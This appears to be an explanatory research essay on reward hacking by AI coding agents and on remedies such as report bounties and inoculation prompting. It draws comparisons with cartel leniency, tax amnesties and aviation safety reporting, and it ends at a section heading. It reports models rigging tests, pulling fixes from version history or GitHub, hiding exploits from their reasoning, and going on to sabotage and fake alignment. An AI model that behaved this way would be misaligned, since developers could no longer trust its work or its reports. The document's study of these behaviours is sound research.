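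Warning agents in the prompt that a human auditor would review every file change worked less well on the same tasks. Gaming fell from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but hardly changed for the other three models that gamed.

The follow-up does not isolate the effect of permission to report, because the same instruction also told the models that the specification took priority over the test. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that a bare rule could be nearly as effective. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gamed 22 of 60 impossible tasks from the simpler ImpossibleBench set, but only one when the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" was added to its prompt. When the prompt instead said that someone would review the work, or just that the session was recorded, it gamed between six and eight. None of these sentences measurably changed Sonnet's success on the ordinary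 tasks. The same model had never gamed in the other study, so a clean record on one set of impossible tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

Ghosh's small pilot comes closer to testing an exit. An agent built on Qwen3.5-4B could submit its work as either "done" or "not done". When the prompt included "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the agent chose "not done" in all 12 impossible runs. Without that sentence, and with more pressure in half the runs, it chose "not done" in eight of 12 and openly described the problem in the other four.

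An option to stop that appears only after several failures would come too late in some cases. Of the 55 gamed solutions that Ghosh collected from Claude models, 16 contained the shortcut in their first draft, before the agent had run any tests. The models were also far more open when asked for a final report. They named the shortcut in all 55 cases, although Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it during the task in any of their 52.

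None of these experiments trained a model, and training could easily undo the effect. In the payoff model, an agent passes the hard problem 10% of the time by honest work and 50% of the time by gaming. If stopping earns nothing, training favours gaming over stopping. If stopping earns 0.6, it beats both gaming and honest work, so the agent learns to stop on every hard problem. A trainer could avoid this by altering some tasks, as Zhong and colleagues did, and rewarding stopping only on those. But that would train the agent on contradictions the trainer planted, and the most important flaws are the ones nobody knows about.

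### A bounty for showing how to game the task

A report bounty rewards an agent for telling developers about task flaws they may have missed. In *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, published by March 2026, Roger Dearnaley proposed giving an agent a tool for reporting that a training task can be gamed. If judges accept the report, the agent scores more than it would for passing, perhaps 110%. A person then confirms the flaw, and the developer repairs or withdraws the task. Dearnaley argues that a helpful and honest person who noticed a hole in an exam would tell the examiners, so the reward reinforces the character that developers want the model to have.

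Dearnaley suggests that the agent could prove an exploit works by submitting two short answers that differ by a few lines. Both should obviously fail the task, but one passes because it contains the exploit. In the programming task where a model could replace the function run_tests(), both answers might make no attempt at the problem, and only one would define a run_tests() that returns immediately. If that one passes, the grader is flawed. Judges then only have to confirm that the few differing lines do what the report describes.

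Others have suggested different checks in online discussions of the idea:

- **A weaker model follows the instructions.** The agent writes down how to use the exploit, and the developer gives these notes to a less capable model. If the flaw is real, that model's score should jump on a random sample of tasks. It also has to agree that the notes describe an exploit, since good advice on solving the problems would raise its score too.
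- **The agent attempts a rigged task.** For an exploit that works everywhere, the developer can set a task with no honest route to any reward. Any score above zero then proves the point.
- **The agent shows something it should not have.** If it can produce the contents of a protected file or reach a blocked network, ordinary software can confirm the breach without any judgement by a model.

These checks suit graders that run code, but they help less when the grader is a language model, as in the medical and biography tasks, because whether an answer deserved its score is then a matter of opinion. An agent may also learn to fool a model that judges its reports, so Dearnaley proposes using a committee of large models with different prompts, letting them question a copy of the agent, and having a person confirm the result. If the agent's demonstration fails, a model trained to game tasks could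 try to make the reported exploit work.

Human review would be the slowest part of handling reports. Many copies of an agent attempt tasks at once, so a single flaw could produce hundreds of reports before anyone had checked the first. A developer who paused each reported task would need replacements ready.

### When false reports pay

Suppose that an accepted report earns 1.1, a pass earns 1, and a failure or rejected report earns 0. On a sound task that the agent passes 10% of the time, honest work averages 0.1. If the judges accept 20% of false reports, inventing a flaw averages 0.22. Honest work earns more only if the judges accept fewer than about 9% of false reports. The incentive to invent flaws is greatest on the hardest tasks. On a task that the agent passes 1% of the time, the judges would have to accept fewer than 1% of false reports for honest work to earn more.

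The judges must also recognise true reports. If a loophole always works, silent gaming earns 1, so reporting it for a bounty of 1.1 is better only if the judges accept more than about 91% of true reports. A bounty of 1.5 would lower that requirement to 67% but also raise the payoff of a false report to 0.3.

The results depend heavily on what happens after a report is rejected. The table assumes a bounty of 1.1 and judges who accept 20% of false reports and 95% of true ones. For comparison, honest work on the sound task earns 0.10 on average, and gaming the flawed task without reporting it earns 1.

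| What follows a rejected report | False report on the sound task | True report on the flawed task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent scores 0 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| The agent loses 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.03 |
| The agent attempts the task honestly | 0.30 | 1.05 |

A modest penalty removes the incentive to file false reports and only slightly reduces the reward of truthful agents. Dearnaley prefers a gentler rule for occasional mistakes, under which a rejected report brings neither reward nor penalty and the agent attempts the same task again without the option of reporting. This protects an agent whose true report failed to persuade the judges. But as the last row shows, it also lets an agent make a false report and then try the task without penalty. If the judges accept even a few false reports, an agent earns more reward by inventing a flaw first and working honestly if the report is rejected than by working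 honestly from the start.

The proposal therefore needs its other safeguards. Dearnaley would penalise a model that reports too often and mix in some tasks the developer is confident nobody can game, including some very hard ones. A report on one of those tasks is almost certainly false, so the share of such reports that the judges accept would show the developer how easy the judges are to fool. Even strict judges may not be enough. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for finding bugs too high, false reports spread during training even though none of them earned a reward.

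Dearnaley would also plant known loopholes in other tasks. An agent that reports the loophole would collect the bounty. Trainers would investigate an agent that doesn't report it, and punish it severely if it used the loophole. A commenter asked how a trainer could punish an agent after the event. Dearnaley preferred to return to a copy of the model saved before the gaming, correct the score and resume training from there, because gaming tends to spread quickly once it starts.

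### The attempt that a report exposes

An agent may discover an exploit by using it. If the trainer then punishes the gamed attempt, the agent does better by not reporting the exploit, as in the payoff model when a confession triggered a penalty. One suggested remedy is to ask the agent to report exploits only after the task, and to let the bounty affect only how it writes the report, as in confession training.

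The trainer could let the gamed attempt keep its reward, but that would reinforce the gaming until someone repaired the task. The trainer could instead drop the attempt from training, as in screening, and use the task again after the repair. But an agent that spots an exploit early and expects a report to remove the attempt from training would then have nothing to gain from doing the task well. That seems a smaller problem than teaching the agent to hide what it found.

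A harder objection is that the bounty trains agents to look for ways to cheat. Dearnaley accepts that it might make a model better at breaking into systems, which less honest users could exploit. He hopes that explicitly asking the model to look for ways to cheat during training would keep it from doing so elsewhere. Inoculation prompting relies on the same reasoning.

Dearnaley described the idea as untested and thought outside researchers would struggle to test it without a leading AI company's cooperation. A similar proposal in the summer of 2026, prompted by OpenAI agents' intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, also included no experiment, because its proposer lacked the resources to run one and invited others to try. For now, the case for bounties is based on arithmetic like that above, which uses acceptance rates nobody has measured.

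### Permission in advance

Inoculation prompting presents gaming as acceptable in the training prompt. It leaves the loophole and its reward in place, but is meant to change what else the model learns from using the loophole. The main evidence comes from work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to game coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct emergent misalignment. With inoculation prompting, the models still learned to game the tasks, but mostly did not develop the wider misconduct.

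The usual explanation is that rewarding a behaviour also shapes the model's broader character. A model that games a task against its developers' wishes is acting like an assistant that cheats, so rewarding it also strengthens the other traits of such an assistant. If the prompt allows gaming, a helpful assistant could act the same way.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described two ways to game them. They then tested the trained models in invented situations, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Learning to game tasks raised the overall misconduct score. Adding sentences such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in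 this case" to the training prompt kept the score close to that of models that had never learned to game tasks.

They also tried giving permission earlier. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of gaming and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to game, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given no permission. Evidently, a model's stated belief that gaming is acceptable did not have the same effect as permission in the prompt.

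Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's findings have had less clear results. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models for the UK AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned to game their tasks, but wider misconduct appeared only in some tests and some runs. A reader pointed out that the prompt asking the model to game had produced the highest average rate of misconduct, the opposite of what Anthropic reported. Golechha and colleagues replied that the rates were too low and uncertain to conclude much from.

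Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found essentially no wider misconduct in Kimi K2.5 or GPT-OSS 120b, although both learned to game tasks frequently. They then reversed the method by telling a model in training that gaming was terrible and that it must never do it. If breaking a rule damages a model's character, this warning should have increased misconduct. Gaming fell briefly and then recovered, and their measures of misconduct hardly changed. The model never mentioned the warning in its reasoning, so it may have learned to ignore it. Unlike Anthropic's training, theirs used no invented documents about gaming, and it included a wider range of exploits than the Institute's study.

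Prohibiting gaming while the reward still encourages it seems to produce some of the same concealment as penalizing it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models under prompts that ranged from requesting gaming to prohibiting it. A ban delayed gaming and made it less common, but every model still learned it. Under a ban, the models often left the exploit out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate. One of them could still identify the exploits as gaming when asked, yet described its own use of them as preventing gaming.

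### What permission leaves unsolved

Inoculation prompting does not reduce gaming during training, and it may help the model learn exploits faster. An attempt that passes by gaming also teaches the model little about the task. The hope is that the model will stop gaming once it no longer has permission, but it does not always stop. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* notes that Anthropic's inoculated models still gamed tasks after training and were still somewhat misaligned. It also says Anthropic probably used the method on Claude Opus 4.6, which games impossible tasks and occasionally possible ones.

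Misconduct that seems to be gone may also return in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of insecure code, lies and a Hitler persona, using prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models did well on standard tests of misconduct, but they misbehaved again when given prompts that resembled the training prompt, including harmless prompts and even some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, both of which make the training more like reinforcement learning. A developer who tests a model trained this way only on ordinary questions could therefore miss the problem.

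Anthropic found that repeating the training data more times sometimes weakened the protection. Redwood Research suggests that the protection may fade in reinforcement learning because the prompt recommends gaming on every task. Reading the prompt then earns the model no extra reward, and it may learn to game with or without permission. Mixing in tasks where the prompt forbids gaming and a sound grader enforces the ban might reward the model for continuing to attend to the prompt.

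Redwood Research proposes a second defence. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer would give the model a mild desire to score well on the task in front of it, so that when training rewards gaming, it reinforces this desire and not something more dangerous. Once the model is in use, the developer would tell it that it will receive full marks whatever it does, which should remove the motive to game. The model would have to believe this, and it would still need some other motive to do good work. Redwood had not published results when it made the proposal. It suggests several ways to instil the desire, including training on invented documents, the technique that backfired for Jose and Stastny.

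### Repairing the tasks

Some inoculation prompts tell the model that gaming helps developers find and fix flaws. That is true only if someone fixes the flaws, which takes considerable work. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a model to work as a team of agents, describes 305 fixes to 114 code repositories that held training environments. The researchers inspected the run every one to three days, covering about 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. The table lists some of the flaws they repaired. Many of their other fixes were for crashes and similar faults unrelated to gaming.

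| Flaw | Example | Environments affected |
|---|---|---|
| The environment returned part of the answer | Each failed submission listed the hidden tests by name, with their results | 60 |
| The task or its grading was wrong | The reference answer contained an error | 34 |
| A constant answer scored well | A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score | 16 |
| Agents delegated work they were meant to do | A server supposedly written in the language Rust just started one written in Python | 15 |
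| Agents could recover the solution | The project's version history contained the later fix | 14 |

When one way of gaming a task was blocked, agents often found another. After the engineers removed the later fixes from the version history of one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In another environment, agents had to write a compiler, but one instead stored the correct outputs for the public test programs in a table. The environment renamed parts of each program before testing to prevent this, but the table ignored names, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247. The best honest score was 289. Rewriting the programs more thoroughly made the table fail 98.6% of the time, but Zarov and colleagues regard new programs for every test as the only complete fix.

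This experience partly supports the idea of a bounty. The agents' attempts revealed many kinds of flaw that earlier code reviews had missed. A program that prints "error" for everything and still scores well is also the kind of useless answer that Dearnaley wants agents to submit as proof. However, Zarov and colleagues found these flaws without rewarding reports, by searching the logs and examining the highest-scoring sessions. A bounty would justify the risk of false reports only if it exposed flaws that such an audit misses, or exposed them sooner. A developer who tests a repair only against the reported exploit may also leave a similar one open.

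Repairs can also damage a task. Some of the new safeguards blocked legitimate programs, and wrongly scoring good work as zero trains the model away from it, just as penalizing the model over a monitor's false alarm does. Zarov and colleagues therefore tested their safeguards on agents' actual attempts and designed blocks that the environment could reverse.

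## Leniency and amnesty for people and firms that break rules

Report bounties remain untested on AI agents, but for decades governments have offered reduced penalties, and sometimes payments, to people who report their own offences. Price fixing, tax evasion and illegal pollution usually bring the offender a gain, as gaming does, unlike the honest mistakes that hospitals and airlines ask staff to report. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a reduced penalty for reporting preserves deterrence only if it is about as large as the average penalty for offenders who stay silent, including those who are never caught. Real schemes differ in how much of the gain they take back, how likely the authority is to find the offence without a report, and how well it can check a report.

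| Scheme | Does the offender give back the gain? | Chance of detection without a report | Can the authority check the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel leniency | Partly: the company has to compensate victims but escapes the fine | Unknown, and higher if a partner might report first | Yes, against the evidence the applicant must supply |
| One-time tax amnesty | Sometimes only a small part of it | Low for money hidden abroad | Poorly, if the amnesty accepts partial reports |
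| Standing tax disclosure | Usually all of it, with interest | Low until a leak or treaty exposes the accounts | Yes, from bank records the taxpayer has to supply |
| Environmental self-disclosure | Usually: the discount applies to the punitive part of the fine | Depends on how often inspectors visit | Yes, by inspecting the site |

### Why discovered offences are a poor measure

An authority can discover more cartels after introducing leniency even if the policy has failed. Suppose it used to discover 10 of the 100 cartels operating in a country each year, and with leniency it discovers 20. If there are still 100 cartels, it is now catching 20% of them. If there are only 50, it is catching 40%, and the policy is a great success. If there are 200, it is still catching only 10%, and the policy has failed. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*,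 warn that large reductions in fines for every member of a cartel could produce many reports while encouraging more firms to form cartels.

The kind of offence that comes to light also changes. *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) interprets this using a theory by the economists Harrington and Chang. When a policy makes detection more likely, the weakest cartels collapse at once, before anyone finds them. The authority then discovers cartels from the sturdier group that remains, so the average cartel it uncovers has lasted longer. If the policy keeps working, this average later falls. An early rise in the average duration of discovered cartels may therefore be a sign that the policy is working.

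### How cartel leniency works

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices or share out a market. The United States introduced leniency for cartels in 1978 and substantially revised it in 1993. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy* explains that the first company or individual to report its part in a cartel avoids prosecution if it cooperates with the investigation and meets other conditions.

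The applicant gets this protection in stages. The Justice Department (2022) explains that an applicant first holds a "marker" while the two sides confirm that it meets the requirements. Once it has supplied enough information, it receives a conditional letter. It stays at that stage until it shows that it qualifies, including by providing evidence of the offence. A company therefore cannot get immunity with an unsupported claim, which limits false admissions.

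Before April 2022, a company seeking antitrust leniency from the US Department of Justice only had to end the illegal activity promptly after discovering it. Now it must also report the activity promptly, according to JD Supra. Although leniency removes the punishment, the company must also make its best efforts to compensate victims, as the Daily Journal's *US DOJ gives important new guidance for antitrust leniency* explains.

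Rewarding only the first cartel member to report makes silence riskier. Suppose the fine is 100 and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering an offence by itself. A lone offender would expect to pay 10 on average by staying silent. A cartel member that thinks its partner has a 50% chance of reporting first would expect to pay 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10, or 55. Much of the pressure to report comes from distrust between partners, which is absent when an agent works alone.

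Firms that run several cartels can also choose which one to report. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that linking leniency across products may give firms a reason to form a "sacrificial cartel" in a less valuable product, so that they can apply for leniency there and reduce the chance of conviction in a more valuable one. The Justice Department (2017) has a policy called Penalty Plus for companies that plead guilty to one antitrust offence but leave others unreported.

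### Cartels before and after leniency

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed every US cartel indictment and similar charging document from a 20-year period that included the 1993 reform. By Borrell and colleagues' account, discoveries peaked after the reform and then fell back to their earlier level. The peak suggests that the authority began to catch a larger share of existing cartels. The later fall could mean that fewer firms were forming cartels, or that the authority had already exposed many of the existing ones.

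Miller therefore used a model of cartel behaviour to infer the number of cartels from the number of discoveries. The results were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence, but the conclusion about undiscovered cartels depends on the model. The economist Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996.

Leniency began in 1996 in the European Union and in 2008 in Spain, so Borrell and colleagues could compare cases from one jurisdiction with cases from the other. They collected 243 cartel cases and excluded 16 that involved only business associations. After leniency began, the average duration of discovered cartels roughly doubled in the short run and fell by about 57% in the long run, as Harrington and Chang's theory predicts for an effective policy.

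Part of the long-run fall in cartel duration could simply reflect when the data end. A Spanish cartel that formed after leniency began in 2008 and was punished by 2018 cannot have lasted more than about ten years, whereas an older one could have run for decades. Borrell and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether leniency makes undetected cartels more stable.

Authorities have come to depend on these reports. Of the 104 European cases to which leniency applied, 75 began with a leniency application, as did 23 of the 27 Spanish cases. Borrell and colleagues note a concern that authorities may move staff from their own investigations to handling applications. If they did, firms that trusted their partners not to apply would face less risk in staying silent.

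Researchers can use profit margins to check whether leniency reduces collusion without having to discover cartels. *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* covers firms in 63 countries and territories between 1990 and 2012. Leniency led to more detected cartels and lower margins for the affected firms, which supports the view that leniency reduced collusion. But the firms also acquired other firms, which is another way to gain power over prices.

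### A market where researchers can see every cartel

In a laboratory, researchers can count the offences that an authority would miss. Bigoni and colleagues paid 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome to run imaginary firms that competed in pairs. In each round, the two firms could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel. Each then privately chose a price from 0 to 12. If they competed normally, both would charge 3 and earn 100. If both charged 9, each would earn 180, but a firm that cut its price to 7 would earn 296 and leave its partner with 20.

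The main experiment compared no enforcement with three kinds of enforcement. Under all three, an authority had a 10% chance per round of discovering a cartel and fining each member 200. The average fine of 20 per round was much smaller than the 80 a successful cartel added to each firm's profit, and the fine stayed the same however much the cartel had earned. A member could also report the cartel, either secretly after choosing a price or openly after seeing the partner's price. With fines alone, both members paid 200 after a report. With leniency, a member who alone reported the cartel paid nothing, and with rewards, that member also collected the partner's fine.

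| Outcome | No enforcement | Fines alone | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs without a cartel that formed one in a given round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Share of the time that pairs were in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance per round that a member reported an existing cartel | Not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
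| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Leniency cut the time that pairs spent in cartels to less than half of what it was under fines alone. Yet customers paid about as much as they did with no enforcement, because the remaining cartels charged more. The average cartel price of 7.0 under leniency slightly exaggerates this increase, because a report ends the cartel and the average therefore leaves out any price war that follows. But new cartels also charged more in their first round, at 6.7 under leniency compared with 5.9 without enforcement.

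Bigoni and colleagues suggest that betrayal had become more costly. After a secret report, partners rarely formed another cartel and often fell into a long price war. Participants who undercut a partner they had worked with for at least one round later earned an average of 119 per round under leniency, compared with 160 under fines alone. Fear of that outcome seems to have kept the surviving cartels together.

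With fines alone, some participants used reports to punish their partners. When only the partner had cheated on the agreed price, participants reported the cartel in 29% of cases, although doing so cost them 200 too. In an extra treatment in Rome, Bigoni and colleagues kept the fines but removed the option to report, and the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6. The threat of a costly report had been helping cartels enforce their agreements.

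The participants were students in two-firm markets. Real cartels usually have more members, so Bigoni and colleagues doubt that costly revenge matters much in them. They think the drop in cartel formation under leniency is more likely to apply outside the laboratory. For developers, the prices illustrate that a lower rate of gaming may not reduce damage proportionately.

### When a reward creates offences

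With rewards, a participant who undercut their partner and secretly reported the cartel could earn 296 + 200 = 496 in one round, while the partner lost 180. Participants reported 118 of the 120 cartels that formed in the first round. They tried to start cartels in 48% of opportunities, compared with 38% under leniency. Most wanted to trick their partner and collect the reward.

The reward therefore created offences, but they did little harm. The average price was the lowest of the four, though still above the 3 that theory predicts for competitors. When Bigoni and colleagues counted only cartels that kept prices high for at least one round, the formation rate was 1.7% under rewards and 5.3% under leniency. An earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten found that rewards did not increase deterrence. Its participants played only one round, so they had less chance to learn that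 partners would betray them.

Two partners could also have exploited the scheme by taking turns to report, with each fine paying for the next reward. No pair did so, perhaps because the software let them discuss only prices. An authority can prevent such turn-taking by keeping the reward well below the other members' fines. In AI training, fines don't fund the bounty for reporting, since the trainer just adds reward. An agent that could edit its own grader might introduce a flaw and then report it, so the trainer would need to confirm that the flaw existed before the agent started.

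Authorities have begun to combine leniency for companies with payments to individuals who report misconduct. Employees who took part in an antitrust crime can qualify for US rewards for reporting it, unless they coerced others or clearly led or originated the scheme, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*. An employee may therefore report before the company does. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) covers tips about fraud. In Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies*, experts warn that such payments may push companies to rush their investigations and report suspected misconduct quickly, which could backfire.

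### Forgiving evaded tax

A tax amnesty is a short period, often about three months, in which people can declare hidden income, usually without a fine. A standing disclosure programme is part of ordinary law and has no end date. Langenmayr (2015), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, notes that amnesties often accept people already under investigation and let participants declare only part of what they hid. Standing programmes require people to disclose everything before an investigation begins.

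Tax disclosure programmes also differ in how much of the gain the evader keeps. In Langenmayr's comparison of OECD countries, all the standing programmes collect the full unpaid tax, usually with interest, and many add no penalty. Some temporary programmes took far less. In 2008 Italy charged 5% of the disclosed assets, and Greece charged 5% to 8% of the capital in a similar scheme. Switzerland's standing programme waives the penalty for a first disclosure but charges repeat offenders at least 20% of the tax, which discourages people from repeatedly evading and disclosing.

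One-time amnesties seem unlikely to raise additional revenue. Langenmayr cites the economist Stella, who predicted this, and a later analysis by Alm and Beck that confirmed it.

The United States opened a disclosure programme for offshore accounts in 2009, and about 15,000 people used it in seven months. The average participant paid $127,000 in tax and interest and $376,000 in penalties. These terms were lenient only compared with the risk of prison and the usual civil penalty, which was at least half the account balance.

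Langenmayr extrapolates these averages to a total of about $7.5 billion, which is probably too high. In the World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), Langenmayr cites the US tax authority's announcement that its offshore programmes had generated $8 billion. By then, a second programme in 2011 had attracted another 18,000 people.

Disclosure also saves work, the benefit Kaplow and Shavell emphasised. Langenmayr surveyed German tax offices and received 18 answers from 12 of the 16 states. About 60% said voluntary disclosure greatly reduced the work of assessing the tax, though about 16% said it added work because they had to check the facts. Langenmayr estimates that an average case takes staff 6.5 days with a disclosure and 56 days without one. At German staff costs, that is about €2,600 instead of €22,400, a large saving relative to the €38,000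 to €51,000 that the average disclosure brings in.

### Whether forgiveness encourages evasion

In Langenmayr's model, people decide whether to evade tax before they know how likely the authority is to catch them. They may later learn that the risk has risen, for example because a bank employee has sold customer records to the government. A disclosure programme lets them wait for that news before deciding whether to confess.

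Suppose someone owes 100 in tax and would pay 300 if caught evading it. The chance of detection is normally 10% but rises to 60% after a leak, and there is a 50% chance of a leak. Without a disclosure programme, evasion costs an average of 0.35 × 300 = 105, so paying the tax is slightly cheaper. If the government lets evaders come forward and pay only the original 100, the evader will do so after a leak. If there is no leak, the evader stays silent and expects to pay 30. The average cost of evasion falls to 65, which is less than the tax.

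The government could restore deterrence by charging 180 for a disclosure made after a leak, which is the average cost of staying silent at that point. Evasion would again cost 105. This is Kaplow and Shavell's rule applied to the risk at the moment of disclosure. Many schemes exclude people already under investigation for the same reason. An agent that could check whether a monitor had flagged it before deciding to confess would have the same advantage as the tax evader, so a trainer should ask for the report before revealing the monitor's verdict.

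Langenmayr tested the prediction with data on deposits that residents of different countries held in offshore banking centres, relative to the size of each country's economy. Langenmayr estimated what US deposits would have been without the programme from those of Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden, weighted to match US deposits before 2009. After the programme began, US deposits fell less than this estimate. Langenmayr concludes that the programme increased evasion. Applying the same method to other countries, as if they had introduced a programme in 2009, did not produce a comparable gap.

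This is indirect evidence from one country. Deposits in tax havens can belong to companies as well as households, and some owners may pay the tax they owe. The financial crisis and pressure on tax havens were also reducing deposits at the time. The gap widened most in early 2010, when the euro crisis may have led people in the three European comparison countries to bring money home. Langenmayr considers 2009 the most informative year. The programme was also temporary, so the result depends on people having inferred that the government would offer similar terms again.

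Even so, Langenmayr recommends disclosure programmes to governments that mainly want to maximise revenue after administrative costs. Such governments can accept some extra evasion in return for lower collection costs.

### Polluters that report themselves

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces punitive fines for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they find in their own operations. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?* points out that the policy is a formal statement of incentives and conditions, not a law. Correcting a violation also stops the company from saving money by breaking the rule. Companies tend to disclose relatively minor offences, more often failures to file reports than illegal emissions.

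Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Fewer inspections alone could make a compliance record look better, but an earlier version of the research also found a decline in accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

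That earlier version also divided facilities by their past records. Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases and lighter regulatory scrutiny among facilities with good compliance records, but not among those with worse records. The companies chose whether to disclose, so good management may explain both the disclosure and the later improvement. A regulator can still use disclosure to predict good behaviour if it also checks the facility's record before deciding to inspect it less often.

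## Protected error reporting in aviation and medicine

Error-reporting schemes in aviation and medicine exist so that other people can learn from a mistake before it kills someone. They protect the person who reports because that person may be the only one who knows what happened. Companies fix prices knowingly and for profit, but a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace or a nurse who misreads a dose usually does so by accident and gains nothing, so these schemes have little to deter.

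### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That crew told their company, which warned its own pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that there was no system for passing the warning to anyone else.

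The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out data they supplied. The FAA could also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it was asking them to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The FAA then turned to NASA, a research agency with no power to regulate or punish anyone in aviation. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

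The number of reports rose about tenfold, but that does not show how much immunity from punishment mattered, because NASA's arrival also brought the support of the pilots' and controllers' organisations. Better evidence comes from a scheme for reporting near misses that the FAA had run from 1968 to 1971. The agency revoked the promised immunity after about a year. By Eisenbraun's account, reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme.

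### What happens to a report

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what follows:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form, online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the name still attached. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the accident investigators and the FAA, again with the name.
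3. If the report points to a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
5. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, enter selected reports in a public database and destroy the originals.

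The analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The FAA may not use reports sent to NASA to punish anyone, except when they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in another way, for example from a controller, it can still investigate and record that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years do not get this protection.

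These conditions do not require the pilot to report before the FAA finds out, so a pilot could wait a few days to see whether anyone had noticed. In the tax example, the option to wait made evasion cheaper from the start. That option does less harm here because nobody plans an inadvertent violation.

### Reports received and hazards repaired

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In June 2026 it received 11,992, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). NASA issued 35 alerts that month.

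In one early case, a controller cleared a pilot flying at night towards Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave the pilot a heading. Worried about the mountains, the pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. The pilot reported the incident to NASA, which had already received a similar report from the same area. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. Without the reports, there might have been no investigation, because the pilot had survived and nothing had broken. A 2023 alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait.

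It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented. In *ASRS*, a paper on the system's first 25 years, NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. The annual number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic, but that drop does not show whether each flight became safer. NASA also does not verify the reports, which is an acceptable risk because a pilot who has broken no rule gains no protection by inventing a violation.

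### A dispute over immunity

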